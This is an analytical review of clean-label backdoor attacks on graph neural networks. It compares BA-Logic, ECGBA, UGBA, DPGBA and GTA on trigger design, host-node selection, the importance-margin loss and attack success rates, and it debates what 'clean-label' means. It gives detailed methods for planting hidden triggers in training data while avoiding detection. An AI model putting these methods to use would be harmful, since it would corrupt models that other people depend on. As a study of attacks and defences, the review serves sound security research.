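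A second experiment shows how much the choice of hosts matters. Zhang and colleagues gave other attacks the hosts that BA-Logic would have chosen. ECGBA gained the most, with its average ASR over GCN, GAT and GIN rising from 35% to 57% on Cora and from 26% to 55% on Arxiv.

The number of hosts may also have hurt ECGBA on Cora. Zhang and colleagues hid half the nodes during training, which left about 193 per class on average. A GCN with 84% accuracy would misclassify about 31 of those, but the comparison used 100 hosts, so most were probably nodes the surrogate classified correctly. Pubmed has far more nodes per class, so it has no such shortage, but ECGBA did almost as badly there.

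### Is a single node too weak?

Zhang and colleagues blame ECGBA's low success partly on its one-node trigger. The GCN rule gives this only limited support, because it divides by link counts and so gives more weight to a new node with few edges. Suppose a host has four clean neighbours with five links each, counting self-links. A new node connected only to the host has two links and raises the host's count to six. Its features then have weight $1/\sqrt{6 \times 2}$, or about 0.29, in the host's first-layer value, compared with $1/\sqrt{6 \times 5}$, or about 0.18, for each clean neighbour.

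Now suppose the trigger has three nodes, all joined to each other, but only one attaches to the host. That node has four links, so its weight falls to 0.20, and the other two reach the host only in the second layer. Over two layers, without the nonlinear function, the three nodes together have a weight of about 0.20 in the host's final value, compared with about 0.19 for the single node. If all three attach directly to the host and not to each other, their total weight is about 0.47. The way the trigger attaches can therefore matter more than its size. Zhang and colleagues' formulas don't specify how many edges join BA-Logic's trigger to its host.

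In *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of trigger size while testing a defence. They found no public code for two recent clean-label attacks, so they adapted UGBA and DPGBA by taking hosts only from the target class. The table shows the ASR on Cora with 10 hosts and no defence. The combined attack follows the concealment rules of both UGBA and DPGBA.

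| Trigger nodes | UGBA | DPGBA | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.18% | 53.74% | 21.57% |
| 2 | 92.44% | 80.26% | 52.35% |
| 3 | 94.76% | 94.26% | 67.74% |
| 5 | 93.69% | 97.65% | 70.52% |

A single injected node was enough for UGBA, and adding more hardly helped. DPGBA needed three nodes to perform as well, probably because each of its nodes has to look ordinary and so can carry less of a signal. One node can therefore be a strong enough trigger, but it is hard to make it both effective and inconspicuous.

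### BA-Logic: a separate trigger for each host

BA-Logic starts by choosing target-class hosts that a clean GCN classifies with high uncertainty. A small neural network with two layers, the generator, then writes a trigger for each host $v_i$ from the host's own features $x_i$:

$$X_i^g,\; A_i^g = \text{MLP}(x_i)$$

$X_i^g$ contains the features of the three trigger nodes, and $A_i^g$ records which of them share an edge. On Cora, the generator therefore produces 3 × 1,433 = 4,299 feature values and a value for each of the three possible edges. The edge values must be 0 or 1, so Zhang and colleagues use a method from networks with binary weights. It rounds the values but calculates the gradient as if it had not rounded them.

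To attack a new node after training, the attacker runs the generator once on that node's features and attaches the result.

### Measuring importance with gradients

The generator has to produce triggers that matter more to the prediction than the host's clean neighbours do. GNNExplainer can measure this, but it runs a separate optimisation for each prediction, which would be slow and would make it hard to pass gradients back to the generator. Zhang and colleagues use a simpler score:

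$$S(v_i, v_j) = \left\| \frac{\partial\, \tilde{y}_i^{\,t}}{\partial\, x_j} \right\|_2$$

Here $\tilde{y}_i^{\,t}$ is the surrogate's target-class score for the host with its trigger, and $x_j$ is the feature vector of a nearby node. If the score rises by 3 for each unit of $x_j$'s first feature and by 4 for each unit of its second, the gradient is (3, 4). The gradient's length is 5, so a change of length 0.01 in $x_j$ can move the score by up to about 0.05.

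The trigger's features can affect this score because ReLU blocks the gradient wherever a hidden value is negative. In a purely linear model, the gradient would depend only on the weights and the edges. With ReLU, the generator can choose features that make useful hidden values at the trigger nodes positive, which lets the gradient through. This can raise the trigger's importance without raising that of the clean neighbours, because in a two-layer GCN their features don't pass through the trigger nodes on their way to the host's prediction.

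### Why the loss needs a margin

The obvious objective would be to make the trigger's importance as large as possible. Zhang and colleagues instead require it to exceed the importance of the clean nodes by a fixed margin $T$:

$$L_A = \sum_{v_i \in V} \max\left(0,\; T - \left(\sum_{v_g \in g_i} S(v_i, v_g) - \sum_{v_c \in C_i} S(v_i, v_c)\right)\right)$$

$g_i$ is the trigger on node $v_i$, and $C_i$ is the set of clean nodes that can influence its prediction. Suppose a host has two clean neighbours with scores of 5 and 3, its trigger nodes score 1, 1 and 0, and the margin is 4. The trigger's total is 2 and the clean total is 8, so the loss is $4 - (2 - 8) = 10$. After some training, the trigger nodes score 6, 5 and 2, while the clean scores stay the same. The difference is now $13 - 8 = 5$, which exceeds the margin, so the loss is 0. Raising the trigger's scores further doesn't reduce this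 loss, so training can improve the other parts of the objective instead.

Without a margin, increasing importance would always lower the objective. The usual classification loss is about 4.6 when the model gives the desired class a probability of only 1%. If every extra unit of importance lowered the objective by 1, an increase of 5 would more than offset that loss. Zhang and colleagues warn that the gradients could grow without limit and make the victim's model much less accurate.

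This can't happen while the surrogate's weights are fixed, because they limit the size of the gradients. The weights would have to keep growing from one round of training to the next. Zhang and colleagues don't report a test of plain maximisation, but their tests of different margins give some indirect evidence. If $T$ is too high for any trigger to reach, the loss never becomes zero and has the same effect as maximising the difference without a margin. They found that the ASR fell when $T$ or the weight of this loss was too high, which they attribute to unstable gradients in the generator.

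They set $T$ to 32 for Cora and Pubmed, 64 for Flickr and 72 for Arxiv, and explain that nodes with more neighbours need a larger margin. This is because the margin is a difference instead of a ratio. If the clean nodes' scores total 10, a margin of 32 gives the trigger at least 42 out of 52, or 81% of the total importance. If they total 40, the same margin guarantees only 72 out of 112, or 64%, and reaching 81% would take a margin of 128.

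### Making the trigger resemble its host

A second loss, taken from UGBA, makes the trigger harder to notice. It covers every edge inside the trigger and every edge between the trigger and its host:

$$L_U = \sum_{v_i \in V} \;\sum_{(v_j, v_k) \in E_i} \exp\left(-\text{sim}(v_j, v_k)\right)$$

Here $E_i$ is this set of edges, and sim is cosine similarity. An edge adds about 0.37 to the loss if its two nodes' features point in the same direction, and 1 if they are orthogonal.

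The formula has two weaknesses. A trigger node with the features (10, 0) counts as identical to a host with (1, 0), although it passes on values ten times as large. Each edge also adds at least 0.37 to the loss, however similar its nodes are, so the generator can lower the loss by leaving out edges inside the trigger.

The requirement that a trigger resemble its host is harder to meet at test time. During poisoning, the host belongs to the target class, so a trigger that resembles it already pushes the model towards predicting that class. But the node attacked at test time belongs to another class. A trigger for a genetics paper, for example, has to resemble that paper and still make the model predict "neural networks".

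### Training the surrogate and the generator in turn

The victim will train on the poisoned graph, so a trigger designed only for a clean model might not suit the model that results. BA-Logic therefore trains the surrogate and the generator in turn. The surrogate first takes a few steps on the labelled nodes $V_L$, where the hosts $V_P$ carry their current triggers and every label is correct:

$$L_f = \sum_{v_i \in V_L \setminus V_P} \ell\left(f_\theta(v_i),\, y_i\right) + \sum_{v_i \in V_P} \ell\left(f_\theta(\tilde{v}_i),\, y_i\right)$$

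Here $\tilde{v}_i$ is a node with its trigger attached. The attacker then holds the surrogate's weights fixed and adjusts the generator to reduce

$$\sum_{v_i \in V} \ell\left(f_\theta(\tilde{v}_i),\, y_t\right) + L_U + \beta L_A$$

The weight $\beta$ lies between 0.8 and 1.2, depending on the dataset. Zhang and colleagues train both networks for 200 epochs, then attach the final triggers to the hosts.

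The two losses cover different nodes. The surrogate trains with triggers only at the hosts, as the victim later will. The generator trains to move all nodes $V$ in the attacker's graph to the target class, including those of other classes. Its training therefore covers the kind of node the attacker will later want misclassified, even though the poisoned training set contains no such node with a trigger.

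Holding the weights fixed is an approximation. An exact calculation would account for how each change to a trigger alters the surrogate's later training, which would take a lot of computation. In BA-Logic, the generator searches for triggers that the current surrogate already responds to, and the surrogate's next training steps can strengthen that response.

The alternation adds some time. On one A100 graphics processor, BA-Logic took about two minutes on Flickr and two and a half on Arxiv, roughly twice as long as DPGBA.

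### Results with GCN as surrogate and victim

The table shows averages over five runs, with a two-layer GCN as both surrogate and victim. Zhang and colleagues attached triggers to a quarter of all nodes to measure the ASR and used another quarter to measure clean accuracy.

| Dataset | Hosts | ASR | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 100 | 98.52% | 83.78% | 83.59% |
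| Pubmed | 100 | 96.75% | 86.38% | 86.03% |
| Flickr | 200 | 99.98% | 46.21% | 46.05% |
| Arxiv | 200 | 98.04% | 66.58% | 65.82% |

Ordinary misclassification can't explain these results on the two larger datasets, because random subgraphs in the same test had an ASR of 0.00% on Flickr and 0.01% on Arxiv. On Products, a graph with 2.4 million nodes, BA-Logic reached 87.07% with five-layer GCNs after 28 minutes of training.

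On Cora, 100 hosts is a very large budget. It is about half the nodes in an average class in the training graph, and the attacker adds 300 nodes to a graph of about 1,354. The results for smaller budgets are more informative.

| Hosts | ASR on Cora | ASR on Pubmed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65.16% | 62.07% |
| 20 | 87.13% | 88.04% |
| 30 | 92.17% | 94.79% |
| 40 | 94.22% | 95.44% |
| 50 | 96.05% | 95.71% |

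Most of the gain comes from the first 30 hosts. Clean accuracy on Cora was 81.85% with 50 hosts and 83.59% with 100, so differences of one or two points in these tests are probably noise.

As with CGBA, some of the attack's success may not depend on poisoning. The generator learns to move nodes of every class to the target class, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how often its triggers cause a clean GCN to misclassify nodes. The rise from 65% to 96% on Cora suggests that poisoning contributes a good deal, but the generator also produces different triggers when the number of hosts changes, which could explain part of the rise.

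### How much does the importance loss add?

When Zhang and colleagues removed the importance loss $L_A$ from BA-Logic, the ASR fell by a large margin. Choosing the hosts at random also lowered the ASR and made it vary more between runs.

Another experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much the importance loss $L_A$ contributes. They tested UGBA with BA-Logic's choice of hosts, which is almost the same as BA-Logic without $L_A$ because both use a generator with UGBA's similarity constraint. The average ASR over GCN, GAT and GIN was 68% to 71% on the four datasets, compared with 97% to almost 100% for the full BA-Logic. $L_A$ therefore seems to add about 27 to 32 percentage points in their setup.

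Yang and colleagues' results cast doubt on whether an attacker always needs this loss. Their clean-label UGBA omits it but reached 94.76% on Cora with 10 hosts and three trigger nodes. With the same number of hosts, Zhang and colleagues report only 15.29% for their version of UGBA and 65.16% for BA-Logic.

The data split probably does not explain why UGBA did better in Yang and colleagues' experiment. They trained on 80% of the nodes and Zhang and colleagues on half, so 10 hosts were a smaller share of Yang and colleagues' training graph. Both groups also tuned the attacks' settings. The choice of hosts, the target class or details of the code could be responsible, but neither paper tests them separately. Running BA-Logic in Yang and colleagues' setup would show whether the importance loss still helps when UGBA is already this strong.

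## Which samples should carry the trigger, and do they still count as clean?

A clean-label attacker can poison only samples of the target class, but can choose which ones. The earliest attacks used random samples. Most later ones use samples that are hard for a model to classify correctly, which usually raises the attack success rate (ASR). Meguro and colleagues object that some of these samples work like samples with flipped labels, so an attack that uses them isn't clean-label.

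### How the rules rank samples

Xu and Picek, Xing and colleagues, and Sun and Dai choose which samples to poison at random. Zhang and colleagues argue that this wastes part of the poisoning budget on typical samples, whose features predict the class so well that the model hardly learns the trigger. The other selection rules rank samples with a surrogate model that the attacker first trains on clean data.

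Xia and colleagues give each labelled node of the target class the score

$$\text{Score}(v_i) = -\left(p(y_t \mid v_i) + \beta \cdot \deg_i\right)$$

Here $p(y_t \mid v_i)$ is the surrogate's probability for the target class, $\deg_i$ is the number of neighbours and $\beta$ is 0.01. The attacker poisons the nodes with the highest scores. A node with probability 0.50 and 3 neighbours scores −0.53, so the attacker picks it before one with probability 0.40 and 20 neighbours, which scores −0.60.

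Xia and colleagues penalise well-connected nodes because changing one affects many others and could lower clean accuracy. The penalty may also strengthen the trigger. In a GCN layer, a node's own features have a weight of 1/2 if it has one neighbour but only 1/10 if it has nine, so a feature trigger has more effect on a poorly connected node.

ECGBA, the attack that injects one node per host, poisons nodes that the surrogate misclassifies. BA-Logic, which injects three, combines a low probability for the target class with uncertainty about all $C$ classes:

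$$U(v_i) = \left(1 - p(y_t \mid v_i)\right) - \sum_{j=1}^{C} p(y_j \mid v_i)\,\log p(y_j \mid v_i)$$

The negated sum is the entropy. It is zero when the surrogate assigns all probability to one class and highest when all classes are equally likely. The table shows the score calculation for three nodes in a three-class problem.

| Target class | Other classes | $1-p$ | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
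| 0.40 | 0.30, 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.09 | 1.69 |
| 0.95 | 0.03, 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| 0.02 | 0.95, 0.03 | 0.98 | 0.23 | 1.21 |

The attacker would poison the first node before the other two. The surrogate classifies that node correctly by a small margin, whereas it is confidently wrong about the third. BA-Logic can therefore choose a node that ECGBA's rule would exclude. Entropy also affects the score more when there are many classes. On Arxiv, which has 40, it can reach 3.69, while the first part of the score never exceeds 1.

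*Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* tests two rules for selecting whole graphs to poison. One picks the target-class graphs with the lowest confidence. The other counts forgetting events, in which the surrogate classifies a graph correctly in one training epoch and wrongly in the next. Wang et al. (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification via Data Augmentation and Dynamic Poisoning*, also use forgetting events, and update their choice of poisoned samples as the attack proceeds.

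The forgetting rule misses graphs that the surrogate never classifies correctly. They have no forgetting events, so they rank as low as graphs that it always classifies correctly. The confidence rule would pick them first.

### Why atypical samples strengthen the trigger

Suppose we add a harmless molecule with a nitro group to the six in the earlier example. A model that relies on nitro groups will misclassify it as mutagenic. If the attacker adds the four-atom knot to this molecule, the training set will contain a graph with both a nitro group and the knot, correctly labelled "harmless". The model can't fit every label using nitro groups alone, but it can easily fit this exception by using the knot. The same combination appears at test time, when the attacker adds the knot to a mutagenic molecule.

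The push on the model, $1-p$, is also twelve times as strong for the node with a probability of 0.40 as for the one with 0.95. Zhang and colleagues add that atypical nodes are irregular in different ways, whereas the trigger follows a consistent pattern. A model can therefore learn the trigger once instead of learning a separate exception for each node.

The same push explains why label-flipping attacks work best with high-confidence graphs from other classes, and why low-confidence graphs weakened such an attack in *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification*. The paper's explanation is that high-confidence graphs fit the new label better, which seems backwards because a graph that clearly belongs to another class fits the target label worse. But frequently forgotten graphs also helped the label-flipping attack, which the push alone doesn't predict.

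*Graph-Aware Stealthy Poison-Text Backdoors for Text-Attributed Graphs* (2026) selects uncertain nodes even though its attack assigns them the target label. The paper argues that nodes near the decision boundary are easier to redirect. It also selects nodes from all classes so that the poisoned set looks less artificial.

### Tests against random choice

Xia and colleagues compared their rule with random selection on Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, using a third of their usual number of poisoned nodes. Their rule gave a clearly higher ASR on all three. They used the smaller budget to bring out the difference, so the gain may be smaller at the full budget. The test also doesn't separate the effect of low confidence from that of low degree.

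BA-Logic also did worse with randomly chosen hosts on both Pubmed and Arxiv, but Zhang and colleagues say only that these hosts came from the training graph. If some belonged to other classes, their correct labels would have linked the trigger to those classes, and the test would exaggerate the benefit of the selection rule.

The experiments on whole graphs also vary where the trigger goes. The trigger is again a random subgraph with five nodes. The new placement rule, long-distance injection, starts at a random node among those with the fewest neighbours, then repeatedly adds the node farthest from those already chosen. In a chain of nine atoms, a three-node trigger would go on atoms 1, 9 and 5. Joining these three atoms turns the chain into a set of rings, which disturbs the structure of the whole molecule.

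The researchers poisoned 10% of the samples, used a GCN as the surrogate, and averaged the results over ten runs. NCI109 is a set of 4,127 compounds, similar to NCI1. Each cell shows the ASR in percent against GCN, then against GIN.

| Trigger placement | Graphs chosen by | NCI1 | NCI109 | Mutagenicity | ENZYMES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | random choice | 58.84 / 76.65 | 63.25 / 75.42 | 47.87 / 67.50 | 21.53 / 36.18 |
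| least important nodes | confidence | 67.59 / 83.82 | 78.32 / 82.02 | 66.71 / 78.43 | 28.36 / 45.89 |
| least important nodes | forgetting | 69.21 / 83.88 | 74.35 / 80.19 | 63.52 / 74.19 | 26.54 / 41.91 |
| fewest neighbours | confidence | 67.48 / 81.53 | 69.89 / 78.58 | 69.07 / 73.11 | 26.18 / 40.56 |
| fewest neighbours | forgetting | 65.37 / 79.45 | 70.34 / 79.01 | 68.12 / 72.98 | 25.69 / 39.83 |
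| far apart | confidence | 82.93 / 89.42 | 84.88 / 87.91 | 86.23 / 89.17 | 41.36 / 64.67 |
| far apart | forgetting | 74.38 / 87.63 | 78.53 / 84.18 | 79.69 / 84.05 | 39.51 / 53.17 |

Distant placement with low-confidence graphs performed best in all eight comparisons, 12 to 38 points above the fully random attack. Clean accuracy fell by less than 1.5 points in seven of the eight cases and by 2.78 points for GIN on ENZYMES. The ENZYMES test set has only 60 graphs, so a single error lowers accuracy by 1.67 points. The clean models were also only 35% to 37% accurate on ENZYMES, which makes its results hard to compare with those on the other datasets.

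A separate test on NCI1 shows how much of the gain comes from choosing the graphs.

| Model | Trigger placement | Random graphs | Low confidence | Often forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | random | 58.84% | 71.52% | 70.46% |
| GCN | far apart | 75.16% | 82.93% | 81.77% |
| GIN | random | 76.65% | 82.33% | 81.27% |
| GIN | far apart | 85.28% | 89.42% | 87.65% |

On GCN, low-confidence graphs add 12.7 points and distant placement adds 16.3, but together they add 24.1, less than the sum of 29.0. The researchers describe this as a strong synergy, but the two effects seem to partly overlap, perhaps because both changes make a graph's ordinary features less useful.

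On GCN, placing the trigger on the least important or least connected nodes of low-confidence graphs did worse than placing it on random nodes of the same graphs (about 67.5% against 71.52%). Using these nodes may make the trigger less conspicuous, but it also leaves the informative parts of the molecule intact.

Inconsistent results weaken the evidence for selecting often-forgotten graphs. With distant placement on GCN, the method's ASR is 81.77% in this test but 74.38% in the main results, although the settings appear to be the same. If the lower figure is right, the method did no better than random selection, which scored 75.16%.

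### Lending BA-Logic's rule to other attacks

Zhang and colleagues modified six attacks, including ECGBA, to put their triggers in the samples that BA-Logic selects. The table shows each attack's ASR, averaged over GCN, GAT and GIN, before and after this change. EBA-C is a clean-label version of an attack that uses an explanation tool to decide where the trigger goes.

| Attack | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | Arxiv |
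|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | 18.9% → 21.8% | 20.0% → 23.0% | 0.0% → 4.7% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| EBA-C | 29.3% → 33.3% | 31.0% → 34.0% | 32.2% → 34.2% | 28.0% → 31.1% |
| GTA-C | 34.6% → 32.5% | 41.1% → 41.6% | 48.0% → 51.7% | 36.0% → 38.0% |
| ECGBA | 34.8% → 56.8% | 40.7% → 58.4% | 40.7% → 62.1% | 26.1% → 54.9% |
| DPGBA-C | 59.5% → 67.9% | 65.8% → 70.3% | 69.4% → 71.4% | 59.5% → 69.1% |
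| UGBA-C | 68.3% → 68.9% | 68.7% → 68.9% | 68.1% → 68.1% | 70.8% → 70.8% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that every attack improved, but GTA-C got worse on Cora and UGBA-C hardly changed on any dataset. The random subgraph trigger gained at most 5 points, so choosing good samples to carry a weak trigger can't make it effective.

ECGBA's large gain is surprising because its own rule is already meant to select difficult nodes. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to the entropy in BA-Logic's score, which ECGBA's rule lacks. The gain would be useful evidence that entropy helps only if the original ECGBA ran with its own rule, which is uncertain.

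In this version, EBA-C picks the most representative nodes of the target class as hosts, yet it beat the attack that uses randomly chosen hosts. Both use a random subgraph as the trigger. Some difference other than host selection must explain much of the gap, because EBA-C still led by 11 points on Cora when both attacks used BA-Logic's hosts. The result is therefore not strong evidence against choosing atypical hosts.

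Of the 24 clean accuracies reported for the six attacks with their new hosts, 22 match the averages from the original comparison to the second decimal place. New models trained on differently poisoned graphs would be very unlikely to match this closely by chance, so Zhang and colleagues probably copied these figures from the earlier results. UGBA-C's ASR on Flickr and Arxiv also matches exactly, so those two results may not be new measurements. This also weakens the estimate that BA-Logic's importance loss adds 27 to 32 points, because that estimate relies on UGBA-C's figures here.

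### The objection: a misclassified sample acts like a flipped label

Meguro and colleagues allow the trigger only in graphs that the attacker's own model classifies correctly. Their rule would exclude the harmless molecule with the nitro group, because the model classifies it as mutagenic. Adding the knot to this molecule would link the knot to mutagenic-looking graphs with a "harmless" label, as a label-flipping attack does. In their view, the attack's success would then depend on the model's mistakes and overstate what a clean-label attack can do.

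Their own attack, which tailors edge changes to each graph, goes further and uses the target-class graphs farthest from the decision boundary. This reverses the low-confidence rules, but for a reason specific to their method, in which a target-class graph deep inside the target region draws the non-target graph paired with it further in. The objection alone would not rule out a graph that the model classifies correctly with a probability of 0.51.

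The objection is sound as an account of training. A target-class sample with a probability of 0.02 changes the model almost as much as a relabelled sample with a probability of 0.01. Such samples may also account for much of the reported gains. On NCI1, the surrogate GCN in *Boosting Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Graph Classification* was 70.41% accurate. If it made errors at the same rate on the training graphs, it would misclassify about 490 of the roughly 1,640 in the target class. The attacker needs at most 329, so every low-confidence graph in that attack could be one that Meguro and colleagues would exclude.

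### The reply: the label is still true

A chemist who tests the harmless molecule will confirm its label, so a label check would not detect the attacker's changes. Xia and colleagues define an attack as clean-label if the labels agree with the true ones. The attacker is also limited to the atypical samples available in one class, whereas a label-flipping attacker can relabel samples from any other class.

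Meguro and colleagues' rule also makes cleanness depend on the model, so the same correctly labeled molecule can count as clean for a GIN but not for a GCN. This happens in their gray-box tests, where the attacker's model has a different architecture from the victim's. They report that the gray-box attack sometimes did better than the white-box one. They attribute this to graphs that the victim's model misclassifies, and concede that using such graphs breaks the clean-label condition.

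In the attack by Meguro and colleagues, the attacker checks the target-class graphs, then changes their edges to move them towards altered graphs from the other class. Some may then be misclassified, and Meguro and colleagues don't report checking them again. A definition of "clean-label" that applied the check after the changes could also exclude the image attack by Turner and colleagues, which deliberately made correctly labelled images harder to classify.

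The reply is stronger on the definition, because a clean-label attacker is someone who can't alter labels, however the model classifies the samples. But the objection is still a reason to measure whether an attack needs misclassified samples, since such an attack will have fewer to work with when the victim's data is easy to classify. A direct test would compare low-confidence samples that the surrogate classifies correctly with samples that it misclassifies, using the same trigger and budget.

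### Three meanings of "clean"

Much of the disagreement comes from using one word for three conditions:

- **The attacker didn't change the label.** Attacks that poison labelled target-class samples and leave the labels alone all meet this condition.
- **The label is true.** An unchanged label can still be false, because annotators make mistakes. Low-confidence rules may even favour such samples, since a label error is one reason for a model to disagree with a label.
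- **The content looks typical of the label.** A sample can have a true label and still look as if it belongs to another class.

Adding the trigger can also make a correct label wrong, as it may for the molecules that SCLBA alters. This is less likely in node classification, because a paper on neural networks keeps its topic when the attacker attaches a new node to it.

| Attack | Label unchanged? | Label true? | Content typical of the label? |
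|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph (Xu and Picek), SCLBA | yes | uncertain after the change | often, before the trigger |
| Low-confidence or often-forgotten graphs | yes | uncertain after the change | no, by design |
| Meguro and colleagues | yes | uncertain after the change | yes at first, less so after the edge changes |
| CGBA (Xing and colleagues) | yes | usually | often, before the trigger |
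| CGBA (Xia and colleagues) | yes | usually | less than most; the trigger makes the node more typical to the surrogate |
| ECGBA, BA-Logic | yes | usually | no, by design |
| PerCBA | no label to change | not if the model supplies a false one | no |
| Label-flipping attacks | no | usually not | usually not |

Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction for whole graphs. They argue that earlier attacks were visible because they introduced two kinds of anomaly, rare subgraphs and labels that didn't fit the content. Keeping the original labels removes only the label mismatch, so their attack, DPSBA, also trains its trigger to resemble ordinary data.

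Dai and Sun (2024), in *A Clean-graph Backdoor Attack against Graph Convolutional Networks with Poisoned Label Only*, use "clean" for the reverse case, in which the attacker poisons only the labels and leaves every training graph untouched. A search for altered graphs would miss this attack, but a check of the labels could expose it.

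## How does success compare with label-flipping attacks?

Keeping the labels correct usually lowers the attack success rate (ASR), but estimates of the drop range from almost nothing to more than 60 percentage points. The largest estimates come from comparing papers that used different budgets and data splits. When the same researchers tested an attack with and without label flipping, the drop was mostly below 10 points, and it disappeared with strong triggers.

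### Three attacks designed for false labels

GTA, UGBA and DPGBA all use a generator that makes a separate subgraph for each host. In their original form, they also give the host the target label.

- GTA comes from Xi, Pang and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Backdoor*. It trains its generator only to make the attack succeed, and picks its hosts at random. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (2022), its target is a model that has already had its normal training.
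- UGBA comes from Dai, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Unnoticeable Backdoor Attacks on Graph Neural Networks*. It groups similar nodes into clusters and picks representative ones as hosts, which avoids spending the budget on near-duplicates. Its triggers also have to resemble their hosts.
- DPGBA comes from Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Graph Backdoor Attacks*. As *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) explains, it uses adversarial learning to generate triggers that stay within the normal distribution of the data.

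Yang and colleagues ran all three attacks with false labels in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, and Zhang and colleagues ran the -C variants, which keep the correct labels. Each cell of the table gives the ASR against a GCN, first with false labels and then with correct labels.

| Attack | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | Arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | 49.8% / 18.2% | 28.6% / 22.2% | 90.0% / 0.0% | 47.3% / 0.0% |
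| GTA | 97.9% / 32.5% | 94.5% / 38.8% | 100% / 48.1% | 93.7% / 37.2% |
| DPGBA | 94.4% / 59.6% | 95.2% / 64.2% | 91.7% / 69.7% | 92.3% / 59.0% |
| UGBA | 94.1% / 68.3% | 91.8% / 71.2% | 100% / 66.5% | 99.0% / 69.7% |
| Number of hosts | 10 / 100 | 40 / 100 | 160 / 200 | 565 / 200 |

For the three attacks with a generator, the difference is between 21 and 65 points. GTA loses the most on every dataset.

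### Why the table can't give the cost of keeping labels

The main problem with this comparison is that the attacks had different numbers of hosts, as the last row shows. On Cora, the attacks with correct labels had ten times as many hosts and still did much worse, so a larger budget can't explain the label-flipping attacks' advantage there. On Arxiv, however, the label-flipping attacks had almost three times as many hosts. Yang and colleagues also trained on 80% of the nodes, while Zhang and colleagues trained on half.

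Dai, Lin and colleagues measured how much the budget matters on Arxiv when the labels are false. They tested two versions of the random subgraph attack against GraphSAGE.

| Poisoned nodes | Random subgraph (SBA-Samp) | Random subgraph (SBA-Gen) | GTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.06% | 0.08% | 37.4% |
| 240 | 1.7% | 18.1% | 62.4% |
| 400 | 10.8% | 32.1% | 72.4% |
| 800 | 34.5% | 54.3% | 82.7% |
| 2,400 | 75.5% | 85.9% | 94.8% |

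GTA would probably have reached about 56% with 200 hosts, judging by the figures for 80 and 240. GTA-C scored 37.2% with 200 hosts, so the loss on Arxiv may be closer to 20 points than to the 57 in the earlier table. This estimate is rough because the victims differ.

Random subgraphs can fail on Arxiv even with false labels. Zhang and colleagues report an ASR of 0.01% with correct labels and 200 hosts, while one version with false labels reached only 1.7% with 240 hosts. A random trigger needs hundreds or thousands of hosts on a graph of this size, whatever the labels are.

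### Does a larger budget make up for correct labels?

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of hosts on Pubmed while keeping the labels correct. Of the four attacks in the table, they tested only UGBA-C and DPGBA-C with fewer than 100 hosts.

| Hosts | Random subgraph | GTA-C | DPGBA-C | UGBA-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | – | 21.2% | 11.9% |
| 20 | – | – | 49.3% | 34.6% |
| 30 | – | – | 54.6% | 64.2% |
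| 50 | – | – | 57.9% | 64.0% |
| 100 | 22.2% | 38.4% | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| 200 | 22.5% | 38.9% | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| 300 | 23.0% | 38.7% | 64.2% | 71.5% |

The first 30 hosts raise the ASR substantially, but going from 100 to 300 adds less than one point for any attack, so something other than the number of hosts limits the ASR beyond about 100. Zhang and colleagues attribute this limit to triggers that have too little influence on the model's prediction. Their own attack, BA-Logic, did far better with the same 100 hosts.

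The 22% for random subgraphs may not reflect a backdoor. Pubmed has only three classes, so a trigger with no effect could score this high if the test included nodes already in the target class. Zhang and colleagues don't specify whether it did.

### The same attack run both ways

A fair estimate requires keeping the attack, dataset and budget the same and changing only the labels. Two experiments on Cora by Yang and colleagues provide this comparison, though they weren't designed for it. Both used 10 hosts, but in one the attacker gave the hosts the target label, and in the other the attacker picked hosts that already had it.

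| Attack | Trigger nodes | False labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPGBA | 1 | 74.81% | 53.74% |
| DPGBA | 2 | 86.17% | 80.26% |
| DPGBA | 3 | 92.44% | 94.26% |
| DPGBA | 5 | 97.30% | 97.65% |
| UGBA | 3 | 94.13% | 94.76% |

Keeping the correct labels lowered DPGBA's success rate by 21 points with one trigger node, by 6 points with two, and not at all with three or more. The small advantage of correct labels in the last three rows is probably noise, since Yang and colleagues also report 94.35% for DPGBA with false labels and three trigger nodes.

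One explanation is that the model learns a weak trigger only when the poisoned nodes have false labels, but learns a strong trigger even when their labels are correct. Another is that a strong trigger might cause misclassification even in a model that never trained on it, in which case the labels of the poisoned nodes would hardly matter. These figures are consistent with both explanations.

Xing and colleagues tested their attack that copies feature values from a well-connected node with both false and correct labels, poisoning 4% of the nodes each time. The table shows the ASR with false labels first, with values averaged here over all target classes. ARMAConv is another type of GNN.

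| Victim | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 95.8% / 80.4% | 99.5% / 98.1% | 82.2% / 76.0% | 99.5% / 98.8% |
| ChebNet | 96.8% / 87.8% | 99.5% / 98.9% | 93.0% / 89.1% | 99.4% / 98.5% |
| ARMAConv | 97.2% / 89.3% | 99.5% / 99.2% | 92.9% / 89.3% | 79.2% / 84.9% |

The label-flipping attack had a higher ASR than the clean-label attack in 51 of the 69 combinations of victim model, dataset and target class, and a lower ASR in 12. For some classes, the gap is much larger than the averages suggest. For one target class on Cora, the label-flipping attack succeeded against GraphSAGE 98.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for the clean-label attack. The clean-label attack's advantage against ARMAConv on Flickr comes almost entirely from one class, where its ASR was 98.5%, compared with 52.1% for the label-flipping attack.

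The comparison slightly favours the clean-label attack. Xing and colleagues picked the poisoned nodes for the label-flipping version at random from all classes, so about a seventh of those on Cora and a third on Pubmed would already have had the target label. Both versions succeed close to 100% of the time on Citeseer and Flickr, so any difference between them there must be small. The trigger might also fool a model that was never poisoned, in which case the labels would matter little.

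### One name, several results

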